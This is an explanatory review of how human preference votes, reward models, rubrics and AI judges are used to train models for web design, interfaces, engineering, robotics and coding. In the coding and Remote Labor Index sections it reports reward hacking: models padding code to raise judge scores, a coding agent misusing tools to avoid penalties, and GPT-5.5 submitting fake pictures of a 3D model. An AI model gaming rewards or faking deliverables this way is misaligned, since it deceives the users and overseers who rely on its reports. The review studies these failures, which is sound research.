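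### Votes from people who try the page

Public web-design arenas collect far more comparisons than any of these studies. A user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, users also see pages with errors, and the operator turns the votes into a Bradley-Terry score for each model. Arena (2026), which runs Code Arena, had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026.

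The votes mainly serve to rank finished models. Much recent training of models that build websites instead uses automatic checks and AI judges for the reward. *WebGen-R1* (2026), for example, combines checks of a site's structure and functions with a vision model's score for its appearance, and *WebCoder* (2026) scores finished work against a checklist.

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, based on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, directly on 20,160 votes from Code Arena. They tested it on 6,858 later votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the two sites.

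A screenshot shows only a page's first state, so it can't reveal that the button for buying a ticket does nothing. The researchers therefore had a program use each site for 30 actions, such as clicking and typing, and gave the reward model a recording. The program worked in one of three ways:

- A language model looked at the screen after every action and chose the next one.
- A language model planned all the actions at the start.
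- A simple program clicked and typed at random on likely parts of the page.

The reward model predicted votes best when it had both recordings and code, with an accuracy of about 70% (the paper gives both 70.2% and 70.8%). It reached 69.7% with the full code alone and 69.0% with recordings alone, so using the site added little beyond the code. Using the site helped more when Gemini 3 Flash, an existing language model, was the judge. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% with code alone to 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with a recording.

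The researchers then ran the live reinforcement learning loop that was missing from the designer study. They trained another copy of the Qwen model on 14,000 requests, using a reward model whose only input was the recordings. To save time and money, they used random clicking, and they left out games because random clicking is a poor way to play them. They also penalised sites that failed to build or display.

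The trained model's sites built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a model trained with a reward model that saw only code. The trained model also wrote 35.7% less code. Longer code is a known weakness of this kind of training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that when AI judges scored code and still screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. When the judge scored a recording of the page in use, code length stayed stable.

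Among sites that built and displayed properly, training raised the win rate against the original model by 6.7 percentage points. An AI judge made these comparisons, so the people whose votes trained the reward model did not evaluate the results. The judge was calibrated to Arena's data, which makes the gain more believable, but the gain is fairly small.

### Measuring disagreement

A reward model trained on pooled votes learns a single set of preferences for everyone. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much people with design training agree in their preferences. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four mobile screens for each of 100 descriptions, which gave 600 pairs. Twenty designers each judged every pair, making 12,000 comparisons. They had to pick one screen from each pair and could rate it as better or much better.

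On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{0.376}{0.5} \approx 0.25.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. On a similar scale, the writing experts in the previous section on stories reached 0.41 and the general readers 0.08.

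Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same alpha. It would be 0.25 if every pair split the designers 75 to 25, or if they agreed unanimously on a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. In the first case, one reward model could serve most people fairly well on every request, whereas in the second it would be very useful for some requests and useless for others.

The designers agreed more often than chance would predict, but not always. They split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9 on 106 of the 600 pairs, while coin tosses would have produced about 300 splits that close. Agreement also depended on the kind of screen. On average, two designers agreed 72% of the time on forms, but only 54% to 57% of the time on login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms.

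Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 closest pairs. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information at once. They also disagreed about light and dark colours, decorative pictures, and whether one large button should dominate the screen. For one Bible app screen, half preferred the version with decorative images and half preferred the plainer one.

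### One dataset, described twice

In April 2026 the same three researchers published *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026). It almost certainly uses the same data as *DesignPref*, although it presents its 12,000 comparisons as a new dataset. Both papers report 20 people, 600 pairs, an alpha of 0.248, 106 close pairs and 1,378 written explanations. The second paper therefore does not independently confirm the level of disagreement.

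The first paper describes its participants as professional designers with at least a year of experience, while the second describes a range from students who had taken an introductory course to people with design-related jobs. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in training, and the alpha of 0.25 may not apply to a group of experienced professionals.

In the second paper, participants kept 92.7% of their choices on the close pairs when they came back to explain them. They could see their earlier choices, which encourages consistency, but the result still suggests that most of the close splits came from stable differences between people.

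### Averaging everyone's taste

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to train one reward model on everyone's choices. This ranks designs by their average share of wins, so a screen that half the audience loves and half dislikes gets a middling score.

There is a limit to how well this can work. In the *DesignPref* data, people's choices matched the majority's favourite 66.9% of the time when they had a slight preference and 77.7% when they had a strong one. Combining these figures, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would predict about 70% of individual choices. Peng and colleagues tested how close real models come, using pairs that the models had not seen in training:

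| What the model learned from | Individual choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| UIClip without any of these choices | 55.1% |
| UIClip with 360 choices drawn from all 20 people | 56.7% |
| UIClip with 7,200 choices from all 20 people | 57.5% |
| UIClip with 360 choices by the person in question | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 without any examples | 57.7% |

A person's own choices were more useful than twenty times as many choices from the whole group. But even the large pooled model was more than 12 points below the 70% limit, so it failed mostly because it could not predict what the majority liked. Better models could make averaging work much better without personalisation.

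The 2026 paper supports this. Its method uses the choices people made on similar-looking pairs of screens to predict choices on a new pair. With no information about the new person, it predicted 61.1% of choices correctly, compared with 56.5% for UIClip alone in that test. The 4.7-point gain from other people's choices is nearly as large as the 5.1-point gain in the earlier experiment, which used 360 of a person's own choices.

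### Choosing whose taste to follow

A developer could instead collect feedback only from experts. This makes labels more consistent for stories, but the evidence is less encouraging for interfaces. The 20 annotators for *DesignPref* all had some design training, yet their agreement reached an alpha of only 0.25. The professional designers and interface researchers in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed on ranked pairs no more often than chance.

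So the developer also has to decide which experts to follow. Selecting people who agree with one another would raise alpha, but partly by leaving out legitimate tastes. This may be fine for a company that wants all its apps to look alike, where the chief designer's taste is the right target. It makes less sense for a tool that the public will use to build their own pages.

Asking a narrower question can also reduce disagreement. The Qwen Team reports that human evaluators of web pages agreed more often when given a written list of criteria, partly because the list made them less likely to choose a beautiful page that did not work. Criteria probably help evaluators agree more on whether a page works than on whether it should be light or dark.

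### Learning each person's taste

Few users would make 360 comparisons before seeing their first page. The method in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* asks for only eight, which takes two to three minutes. It assumes that a new user's taste is a mixture of the tastes of people who have already made many comparisons, and uses the eight answers to estimate the mixture:

1. Every earlier person starts with the same weight.
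2. The computer picks the pair of screens whose answer should reveal most about which earlier people the new user resembles.
3. After the answer, the weight of each earlier person rises or falls according to how likely that person would have been to give it.
4. To predict the user's choice between two new screens, the computer finds the 100 most similar pairs in the data. It then combines the earlier people's choices on them, giving more influence to people with higher weights.

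Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If $w_d$ is the weight of earlier person $d$, and $P(\text{answer} \mid d)$ is the probability that this person would give the same answer, then

$$w_d^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_d\, P(\text{answer} \mid d)}{\sum_{k} w_k\, P(\text{answer} \mid k)}.$$

Suppose there are only two earlier people, one who picks the darker screen 80% of the time and one who picks it 20% of the time. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the new user picks the darker screen, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and after a second dark choice they are 0.94 and 0.06.

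To test the method, the researchers treated each of the 20 people in turn as the new user and the other 19 as the earlier ones. Eight answers from the new user raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 62.1%. The strongest alternative, a technique from recommender systems, reached 59.8%, and GPT-5.2 reached 56.8% with the same eight answers as examples. The method was already more accurate than both before the new user had answered any questions.

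Peng and colleagues also ran a test with 12 new users. Each user described their taste in writing and made eight comparisons. GPT-5.2 then generated screens for 20 new requests, and the users compared the results of four procedures without knowing which was which:

| How the computer produced the screen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One screen, with no information about the user | 41.3% |
| One screen, based on the user's written description | 47.5% |
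| Best of 16 screens, picked by an AI judge that had read the description | 50.9% |
| Best of the same 16 screens, picked by the new method | 60.4% |

The new method came first in 96.8% of random resamples of the participants, a strong result for such a small group. The AI judge, which relied on written descriptions, and the new method, which relied on actual choices, picked from the same 16 screens but agreed in only 23 of 240 cases. Random picks would have agreed in about 15.

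However, the test did not include a version of the new method that weighted all earlier people equally, which would have ignored the new user's eight answers and relied only on shared taste. Those answers added less than one point of accuracy in the first test, so much of the lead over the AI judge may have come from the other people's 12,000 comparisons rather than from personalisation.

The method also only selects among screens and does not change the model that makes them. If a user likes dense, dark pages and none of the 16 candidates is like that, eight more comparisons won't help. The researchers chose selection because the models that wrote the best interface code were closed and hard for outsiders to retrain. They suggest building personal preferences into the generation step as open models improve.

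## How does it work in engineering, where part of the result can be measured?

In engineering, a program can check a design's strength and cost while people judge its elegance and ease of use. In software, tests show whether code works, and programmers judge whether they would want to maintain it. Developers can combine these measurements and judgments in one reward, but if they do so carelessly, the reward can favour a bridge that looks good but is too weak to stand. There is less evidence for this approach in engineering than for images or stories, and much of it comes from small studies and simulations.

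### Two bridges

Suppose a model proposes two footbridges. Bridge P passes a simulated load test and has a preference score of 0.2. Bridge Q fails the test and has a score of 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose it over P 79% of the time. The simplest way to include the test is to add a bonus for passing:

| Rule | Reward for P | Reward for Q | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
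| Preference score only | 0.2 | 1.5 | Q |
| Bonus of 1 for passing | 1.2 | 1.5 | Q |
| Bonus of 2 for passing | 2.2 | 1.5 | P |
| Only bridges that pass can compete | 0.2 | excluded | P |

Any bonus above 1.3 selects P here. But the scores have no upper limit, so the policy may later find a failing bridge that scores 3, and a bonus of 2 would no longer be enough. The last rule, a gate, doesn't have this problem.

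Adding scores makes sense when people would accept less of one quality in return for more of another. Suppose both bridges pass the load test, but Q costs more. If people see the prices when they compare bridges, the reward model can learn how much price matters to them. If each extra million euros lowers a bridge's score by 0.5, Q's lead of 1.3 in appearance justifies spending up to 2.6 million more. Nobody would accept a bridge that would collapse in return for a better appearance, so the load test should be a gate.

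Gates have problems of their own. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so P's score could just as well be −0.8 and Q's 0.5. If the program then gave every failing bridge a reward of 0, Q would beat P. And if all eight bridges in a group fail, they all get the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. One way to solve both problems is to rank the failures too, while keeping them below every bridge that passes:

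$$R = \begin{cases} \text{share of the required load that the bridge carries} & \text{if it fails,} \\ 1 + \sigma(r) & \text{if it passes,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the preference score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If Q carries 90% of the load, its reward is 0.90, while P gets 1.55.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used a similar ladder of rewards to train a model that writes web apps. An app gets 0 if its format or source code is invalid, 0.1 if the code would fail when run, and otherwise between 0.2 and 1, depending on how well it meets a list of written requirements. The model's pass rate on one test rose from about 27% to 41%, but they also changed how training attributes failures to parts of the code, so the validity checks explain only some of this gain.

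A constraint suits a limit on the policy as a whole, for example that at most one design in a hundred may need rework. Training can enforce this limit by raising the penalty for failures while the failure rate is too high and lowering it once the rate is within the limit. Constraints also help when a check is slow or expensive, because a computer can estimate which designs will probably pass before testing them.

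Designers may not know in advance which properties to maximise and which to limit. *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025) describes an alloy design method that searches over different formulations of the problem. It uses a decision-maker's comparisons or rankings of designs to learn which formulation suits that person. The researchers left live human feedback in real experiments to future work.

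### Finding a good design in a few dozen choices

Reinforcement learning trains a model to handle many different requests. An engineer who only wants one good bridge, and can describe it with a few numbers such as the height of its arch and the thickness of its deck, can use preferential Bayesian optimisation instead. The version in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* works like this:

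1. The tool shows the user two designs, and the user picks the better one. The first four pairs are fixed in advance.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how much the user would like every possible design. It assumes that designs with similar settings have similar values, and it gives each estimate a margin of error, which is smaller near designs the user has already judged.
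3. The tool selects the design with the highest estimate among those already shown, and pairs it with the design that offers the largest expected improvement over it.
4. The user chooses again, and the tool repeats steps 2 and 3 until the user is satisfied.

The model in step 2 treats choices much as the Bradley-Terry model does, but with Thurstone's bell curve in place of the sigmoid function. The expected improvement in step 3 is

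$$EI = (\mu - \mu^{+})\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - \mu^{+}}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the new design's estimated value, $s$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\mu^{+}$ is the estimate for the best design so far. $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of it.

Suppose the best bridge so far has an estimated value of 1.0. A version with a slightly thicker deck has an estimate of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.008. A tall arch unlike anything the user has seen has an estimate of 0.6 but an uncertainty of 0.8, so its expected improvement is 0.158. The tool shows the arch because it has a reasonable chance of being much better than the current best.

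In a small test, five people used the tool to find a given material among 38 computer-generated ones. They needed 8.6 choices on average, compared with 18.4 when the tool picked the second image at random and 17.9 when it always picked the image it was most uncertain about. The images showed surfaces, so the test provides little evidence about engineering.

If people can't judge a design until it has been built, building prototypes may cost more than asking people to choose between them. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) therefore considers comparing new candidates with existing ones. Ten comparisons require 20 prototypes if both designs are new each time, but only 11 if each new prototype is compared with an earlier one.

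### Letting a program check the designs first

An early system for designing bridges combined engineering checks with a designer's taste. *Introducing Machine Learning Within an Interactive Evolutionary Design Environment* (Machwe and Parmee, 2006) describes a program that repeatedly varied simple bridges made of rectangular parts. It ranked each generation by engineering analysis, use of material and some basic rules about appearance. The designer then saw only the top-ranked bridges and scored each one.

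To save the designer work, the program proposed a score for each bridge by copying the score of the most similar bridge the designer had already rated. Over 50 runs, the designer changed an average of 9.2 out of 10 scores at first, but only about 0.5 by the sixth generation. The bridges also became more alike over time, which made their scores easier to predict. Designers may also have corrected fewer scores because they were tired. The study didn't test how much they liked the final bridges.

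A much more recent project applied preferential Bayesian optimisation to car wheels. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, describe a wheel's spokes with nine numbers. Trying a few values of each gave 2,450,000 combinations, most of them useless, for instance because the spokes didn't reach the rim. The researchers, half of them from a Toyota research laboratory, removed these before anyone had to choose:

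1. A program checked the geometry of each wheel.
2. A simulation calculated how the remaining wheels would bend under pressure. Only 30,502 combinations, or 1.2%, passed both checks.
3. A neural network learned to describe the surviving wheels with five numbers instead of nine, and the search for good designs used those five.

Forty people then searched for ten given wheels, making 20 choices per wheel among four options each time. The five-number version led to closer matches for eight of the ten wheels and suggested fewer impossible shapes. A search took under two minutes. In simulations, compressing the description without first removing the bad wheels made the search worse than using the original nine numbers, so the improvement came from removing those wheels and not simply from using fewer numbers.

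The researchers also trained versions in which one of the five numbers tracked stiffness, stress or weight. A user who wants a light wheel can then restrict the search to the lighter half of the range. In simulations, restricting the search this way found target wheels faster.

However, the participants were matching a picture rather than choosing wheels they liked. The structural check was also weak. It set no minimum strength, and a wheel passed if the simulation could compute its bending and stress with every number of spokes from five to ten. Owaki and colleagues warn that real wheels need far more testing, and that incomplete checks might exclude unusual but valuable designs.

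Checking every design in advance is impossible when there are too many of them. Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, let the computer learn which designs pass while it learns the user's taste. It picks the pair A and B with the highest value of

$$P(\text{both pass}) \times E\big[\max(f(A), f(B))\big],$$

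where $f$ is the user's liking. The second factor is the expected value of whichever design turns out better.

This method did better on two mathematical test problems than a simpler rule under which a design that passes automatically beats one that fails. One likely reason is that the simpler rule confuses load-test results with people's taste. If P beats Q only because Q failed the load test, the computer still learns that people dislike bridges that look like Q, and it lowers its estimates for similar bridges that are sound. It is probably better to record the load-test result and the designer's taste separately and combine them only when choosing a design.

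Iwai and colleagues applied the method to online adverts, which had to meet a minimum predicted click rate. In a preliminary study, professional designers' preferences had no positive correlation with actual click rates, which is a good reason to have a program predict them. In a simulation with adverts, the method beat the alternatives only after a practice run on 1,000 random colour schemes. This added little time because the predictor took 0.3 milliseconds per advert, but 1,000 detailed simulations of a bridge could take a long time. Eleven professional designers then tried the tool, and seven to nine of them answered each of four questions about it favourably, but nobody tested whether their adverts were better.

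### Robots that build and handle things

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, a student project at the Swiss university EPFL in 2023–24, trained two simulated robots to bridge a gap with hexagonal blocks. A program could easily tell whether a bridge stood up, but a reward for success alone came too rarely for the robots to learn from. El Amrani, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, therefore used a sum of six measurable features and learned their weights from a person's choices between videos of two attempts. Earlier researchers had tuned the same weights by hand:

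| Feature | Tuned by hand | Learned from choices |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is complete and stable | 4.46 | 3.07 |
| Blocks collapse or collide | −2.54 | −3.78 |
| The robots place a block | −0.74 | 0.41 |
| The gap gets smaller | −0.14 | 0.76 |
| Sides in contact with the new block | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| Opposing sides the new block creates | −0.54 | 0.78 |

The person's choices correctly led to a large reward for success and a large penalty for failure, but also to a small reward for every extra block. Early in training, most attempts collapsed after one or two blocks, so the person preferred the more elaborate failures. The reward for extra blocks made the robots worse at crossing small gaps, where a simple bridge is best.

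A policy trained on the learned weights still succeeded in every test when it always took its most probable action. But technical problems had stopped the collection of choices after 11 of 20 planned rounds, and El Amrani ran most of the tests only once. The project also doesn't show whether preference feedback can make bridges more elegant, because its aim was only to build bridges that stand.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that comparisons can help robots learn, although no person made the comparisons. Robometer is a reward model that estimates a robot's progress on a task from video. For a successful attempt, the training label is easy to calculate, since halfway through the video counts as 50% progress. For a failed attempt, the right label at each moment is unclear, but the attempt as a whole is clearly worse than a success.

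The researchers therefore also trained Robometer to pick the better of two videos. They produced the pairs automatically from a collection of over a million videos of 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. They counted a successful attempt as better than a failed one, an attempt at the right task as better than one at a different task, and a normal video as better than a version that partly runs backwards.

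Robometer's developers tested how well several versions of the reward model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Training on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. A robot arm that trained for up to 45 minutes with Robometer's rewards improved its success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, while a rival reward model led to 55%. With 20 test attempts each, the difference between the two models could still be luck. On a longer task, the success rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with the rival, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck.

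### What it means when a programmer accepts a suggestion

Coding assistants collect human feedback on a far larger scale than any of these design tools. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company uses these responses directly as a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

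$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs about two hours to release a new version and collect responses to it. The model trained on those responses made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

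When a programmer sees a single code suggestion, they decide only whether using it is easier than typing something else. A trivial suggestion, such as a closing bracket, may be accepted 90% of the time, while an excellent suggestion for a difficult function may be accepted 30% of the time. This gap mostly reflects how easy each situation was. Having programmers choose between two suggestions for the same place in the code would show which suggestion was better.

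Rejections are also ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they only stopped to answer the phone. Programmers also often accept code before they have run it or had to maintain it.

Cursor's later work on Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, uses signals that take longer to appear. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, compares versions of the model on real users. Edits from the model trained on users' responses stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent it 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit's survival is probably a better sign of quality than quick acceptance, but bad code can also survive because nobody has looked at it again.

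What the reward left out also affected what the model learned. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to misuse tools on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting incorrect tool use as a failure, and the second by changing the reward. An engineering gate can create the same problem. If training discards bridges that fail the load test instead of giving them a low reward, nothing trains the policy to avoid them.

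### How good is AI at whole projects?

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do real freelance work, including computer-aided design, architecture, 3D modelling, graphic design and web apps. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index contains 240 projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

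When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3% at high effort. The best agents still fail on most of these projects, but they have improved a lot in a year.

Human evaluation takes a lot of work because the evaluator has to open the files in the right software. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and only someone who inspected the 3D model itself could tell. Automatic evaluators gave GPT-5.5 a score nearly three times too high.

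The index measures what agents can do and doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Part of the rise by July 2026 came from better software around the models, including a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The record-holding model also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50.

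## Can written criteria or AI judges replace human choices?

AI judges can already do much of the work that people do in preference training. They cost far less than human readers, answer within seconds and can follow written criteria that anyone can inspect. In the few experiments that compare rubrics with preference training, the two methods perform about equally well. But people's choices seem to contain information that nobody has managed to write down. In a large study from October 2026, written criteria missed more than a third of what a model could learn from real decisions about stories and academic papers.

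### Cheap, fast and open to inspection

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories of up to 4,000 words, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge cost about $60 for the whole training run, on top of about $400 for computing. If each update used eight requests, as the settings suggest, the judge scored nearly 7,700 stories for less than a cent each. By the earlier estimate, having a person compare two short stories costs about a dollar. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the judge cost about $12 for 50 updates on shorter tasks.

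A rubric is also easier to check and change than a reward model. The POLARIS judge gives separate scores for 16 qualities and faults, such as pacing, character and dialogue, and cites evidence from the story for each. When the researchers saw that models trained on the good qualities wrote overwrought prose, they added a penalty for it. With a reward model, they would probably have had to collect new comparisons and retrain it.

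### From a rubric to a reward

In the simplest version, which *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an AI judge decides whether an output meets each criterion on a list. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric for ghost stories gives a weight of 1 to an early appearance by the ghost, 2 to a distinctive narrator and 3 to a surprising ending. A story with an early ghost and a surprising ending but no distinctive narrator scores 4/6, or 0.67. GRPO can use this score as a reward. Unlike a comparison, the score also comes with a separate verdict on each criterion.

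*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this approach on medical and scientific questions. Its rubrics matched people's preferences better when the model that wrote them had a reference answer, so human expertise still contributed indirectly.

One list of criteria rarely suits every kind of writing, so *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what a story or essay must do to earn each score. The policy receives the rubric before it starts writing. POLARIS instead uses one long rubric, which awards up to 100 points for good qualities and deducts up to 151 for faults. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric doesn't mention. For example, a story with 70 points for its qualities, 25 off for faults and a bonus of 3 scores 48 out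 of a possible 108, or 0.44, before further deductions for repetition or the wrong length.

Adding up points loses information. In the ghost story rubric, a surprising ending alone earns 3 points, and so do an early ghost and a distinctive narrator together, though one of these stories may be much better. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from exam design, where questions differ in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. The chance that a story of quality $q$ meets criterion $j$ is

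$$P(z_j = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(q - b_j)\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good stories from bad ones. A network predicts both numbers from the request and the wording of the criterion, and the reward estimates $q$ from all the verdicts together. If good and bad stories have an early ghost about equally often, that criterion will count for little, whatever weight its author gave it.

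### Rubrics against preference training

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, compared the two approaches on Chinese greetings, such as messages for New Year or for a friend's new car. They trained a model with 7 billion weights using one of two rewards:

- A reward model learned from about 6,300 comparisons. AI agents made these comparisons: one argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third decided and a fourth checked the decision.
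- An AI judge followed written principles and gave each greeting a 1 or a 0. The researchers improved its instructions by having another model write bad greetings that were hard to spot, and a third explain the judge's mistakes.

Human experts then decided which of the trained models' greetings were excellent:

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
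| Imitating good greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitation, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitation, then the AI judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| The AI judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The table doesn't support Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is clearly better. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per model, so the judge's best result on common occasions beats the reward model's by about two greetings. When both started from imitation, the reward model was slightly ahead. The judge did have a practical advantage, since it also worked without imitation, while training with the reward model alone never stabilized. But AI agents supplied the comparisons, so the experiment compares two ways of using AI opinions.

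In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a near tie on more general requests. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model with GRPO, using either a reward model trained on preference data or an AI judge with checklists. The average scores on five tests were 37.3 and 37.2, respectively. Training with a third reward, which used only programs to check for keywords and formatting from good reference answers, raised the average to 39.8. This probably worked because complete, well-organised answers score well on these tests, but it would be a poor way to judge a story. AI judges also marked most of the tests.

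Using an AI judge for both training and testing can exaggerate the gains. The POLARIS model was trained with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. When the same judge ranked the models, it put the POLARIS model far enough ahead of Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, to win about 68% of comparisons. In a blind test, people found the two about equally good. They clearly preferred the POLARIS model to the same model before training. The rubric therefore improved the stories, but probably by less than the judge's ranking implies.

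### Scoring against a list is harder than choosing

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks, using different prompts to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some documents against rubrics that legal experts had written for each task, and compared others in pairs. The order from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality order, compared with 0.15 for the order from the rubrics. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

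Single judgments show a smaller difference. The lawyers chose the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. The intended order is also a debatable standard, because prompts for weaker work may have changed the overall polish more than the points in the rubrics. If so, the rubrics measured something real that the lawyers' comparisons missed.

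AI judges showed the same pattern in this study, and there is similar evidence from training. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses a judge that compares outputs on one criterion at a time, such as which of two answers has better evidence. Policies trained this way averaged 63.0 on four tests, against 57.9 when the judge scored each output separately on the same criteria. So a developer who replaces people with an AI judge should probably still ask it to compare outputs.

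### What do criteria leave out?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much written criteria can capture of people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgments in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The data form 42 tasks, such as predicting whether a paper won a prize, a project accepted a piece of code or readers upvoted a story. About 295 million of the judgments are reactions to news outlets' tweets and upvotes on jokes, so the total is a little misleading.

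For each task, the researchers built three predictors:

1. One uses only programs, which might run a project's tests or measure the paragraphs in a story.
2. Another adds written criteria, which an AI judge scores. Criteria for stories included whether the rhythm holds up when read aloud and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
3. The last is a language model that learns directly from the texts and the recorded decisions. It can also use the scores from the other two.

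They compared the predictors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one popular story and one unpopular story at random. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives the popular one the higher score, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect predictor earns 1. For upvotes on stories from r/WritingPrompts, programs and criteria together reached 0.665, and the trained model reached 0.792. The share that the criteria missed is

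$$1 - \frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

This figure is a share of the trained model's improvement over guessing, which the researchers call shared preference. Shared preference excludes purely personal tastes, luck and anything the trained model failed to learn.

| What the researchers predicted | Share missed by programs and criteria |
|---|---|
| Upvotes on stories | 43% |
| How often other papers cite a paper | 42% |
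| Acceptance of a paper | 39% |
| Prizes for papers | 36% |
| Upvotes on jokes | About 15% |
| Coding tasks | 8% to 28% |
| Mathematics tasks | 8% to 26% |

For creative writing and peer review as a whole, the share was 34% to 39%. People's choices between jokes were surprisingly easy to explain, largely through criteria such as misdirection. Criteria also missed nothing when editors picked the best very short stories, but the trained model tends to predict those picks poorly, so there was little to miss. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept.

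What the criteria miss affects which outputs win. When the criteria and the trained model picked different stories for the same prompt, readers' favourite was the trained model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For citations the ratio was 4.4 to 1. The researchers also used both predictors to rank 7,236 AI-written stories. The criteria ranked stories higher for rising action, dialogue and a clear payoff, while the trained model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers didn't ask people which of these AI stories they preferred, and they left reinforcement learning to future work.

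### Estimating the value of criteria nobody has found

A better list of criteria might close the gap. The researchers used four automatic methods to propose criteria in repeated rounds and also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written. For stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665.

To estimate what further searching would add, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If almost every animal in the latest trap belongs to a known species, few species probably remain. Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the latest round that were new, and $G$ the improvement that round brought. The remaining criteria should then add at most about

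$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}.$$

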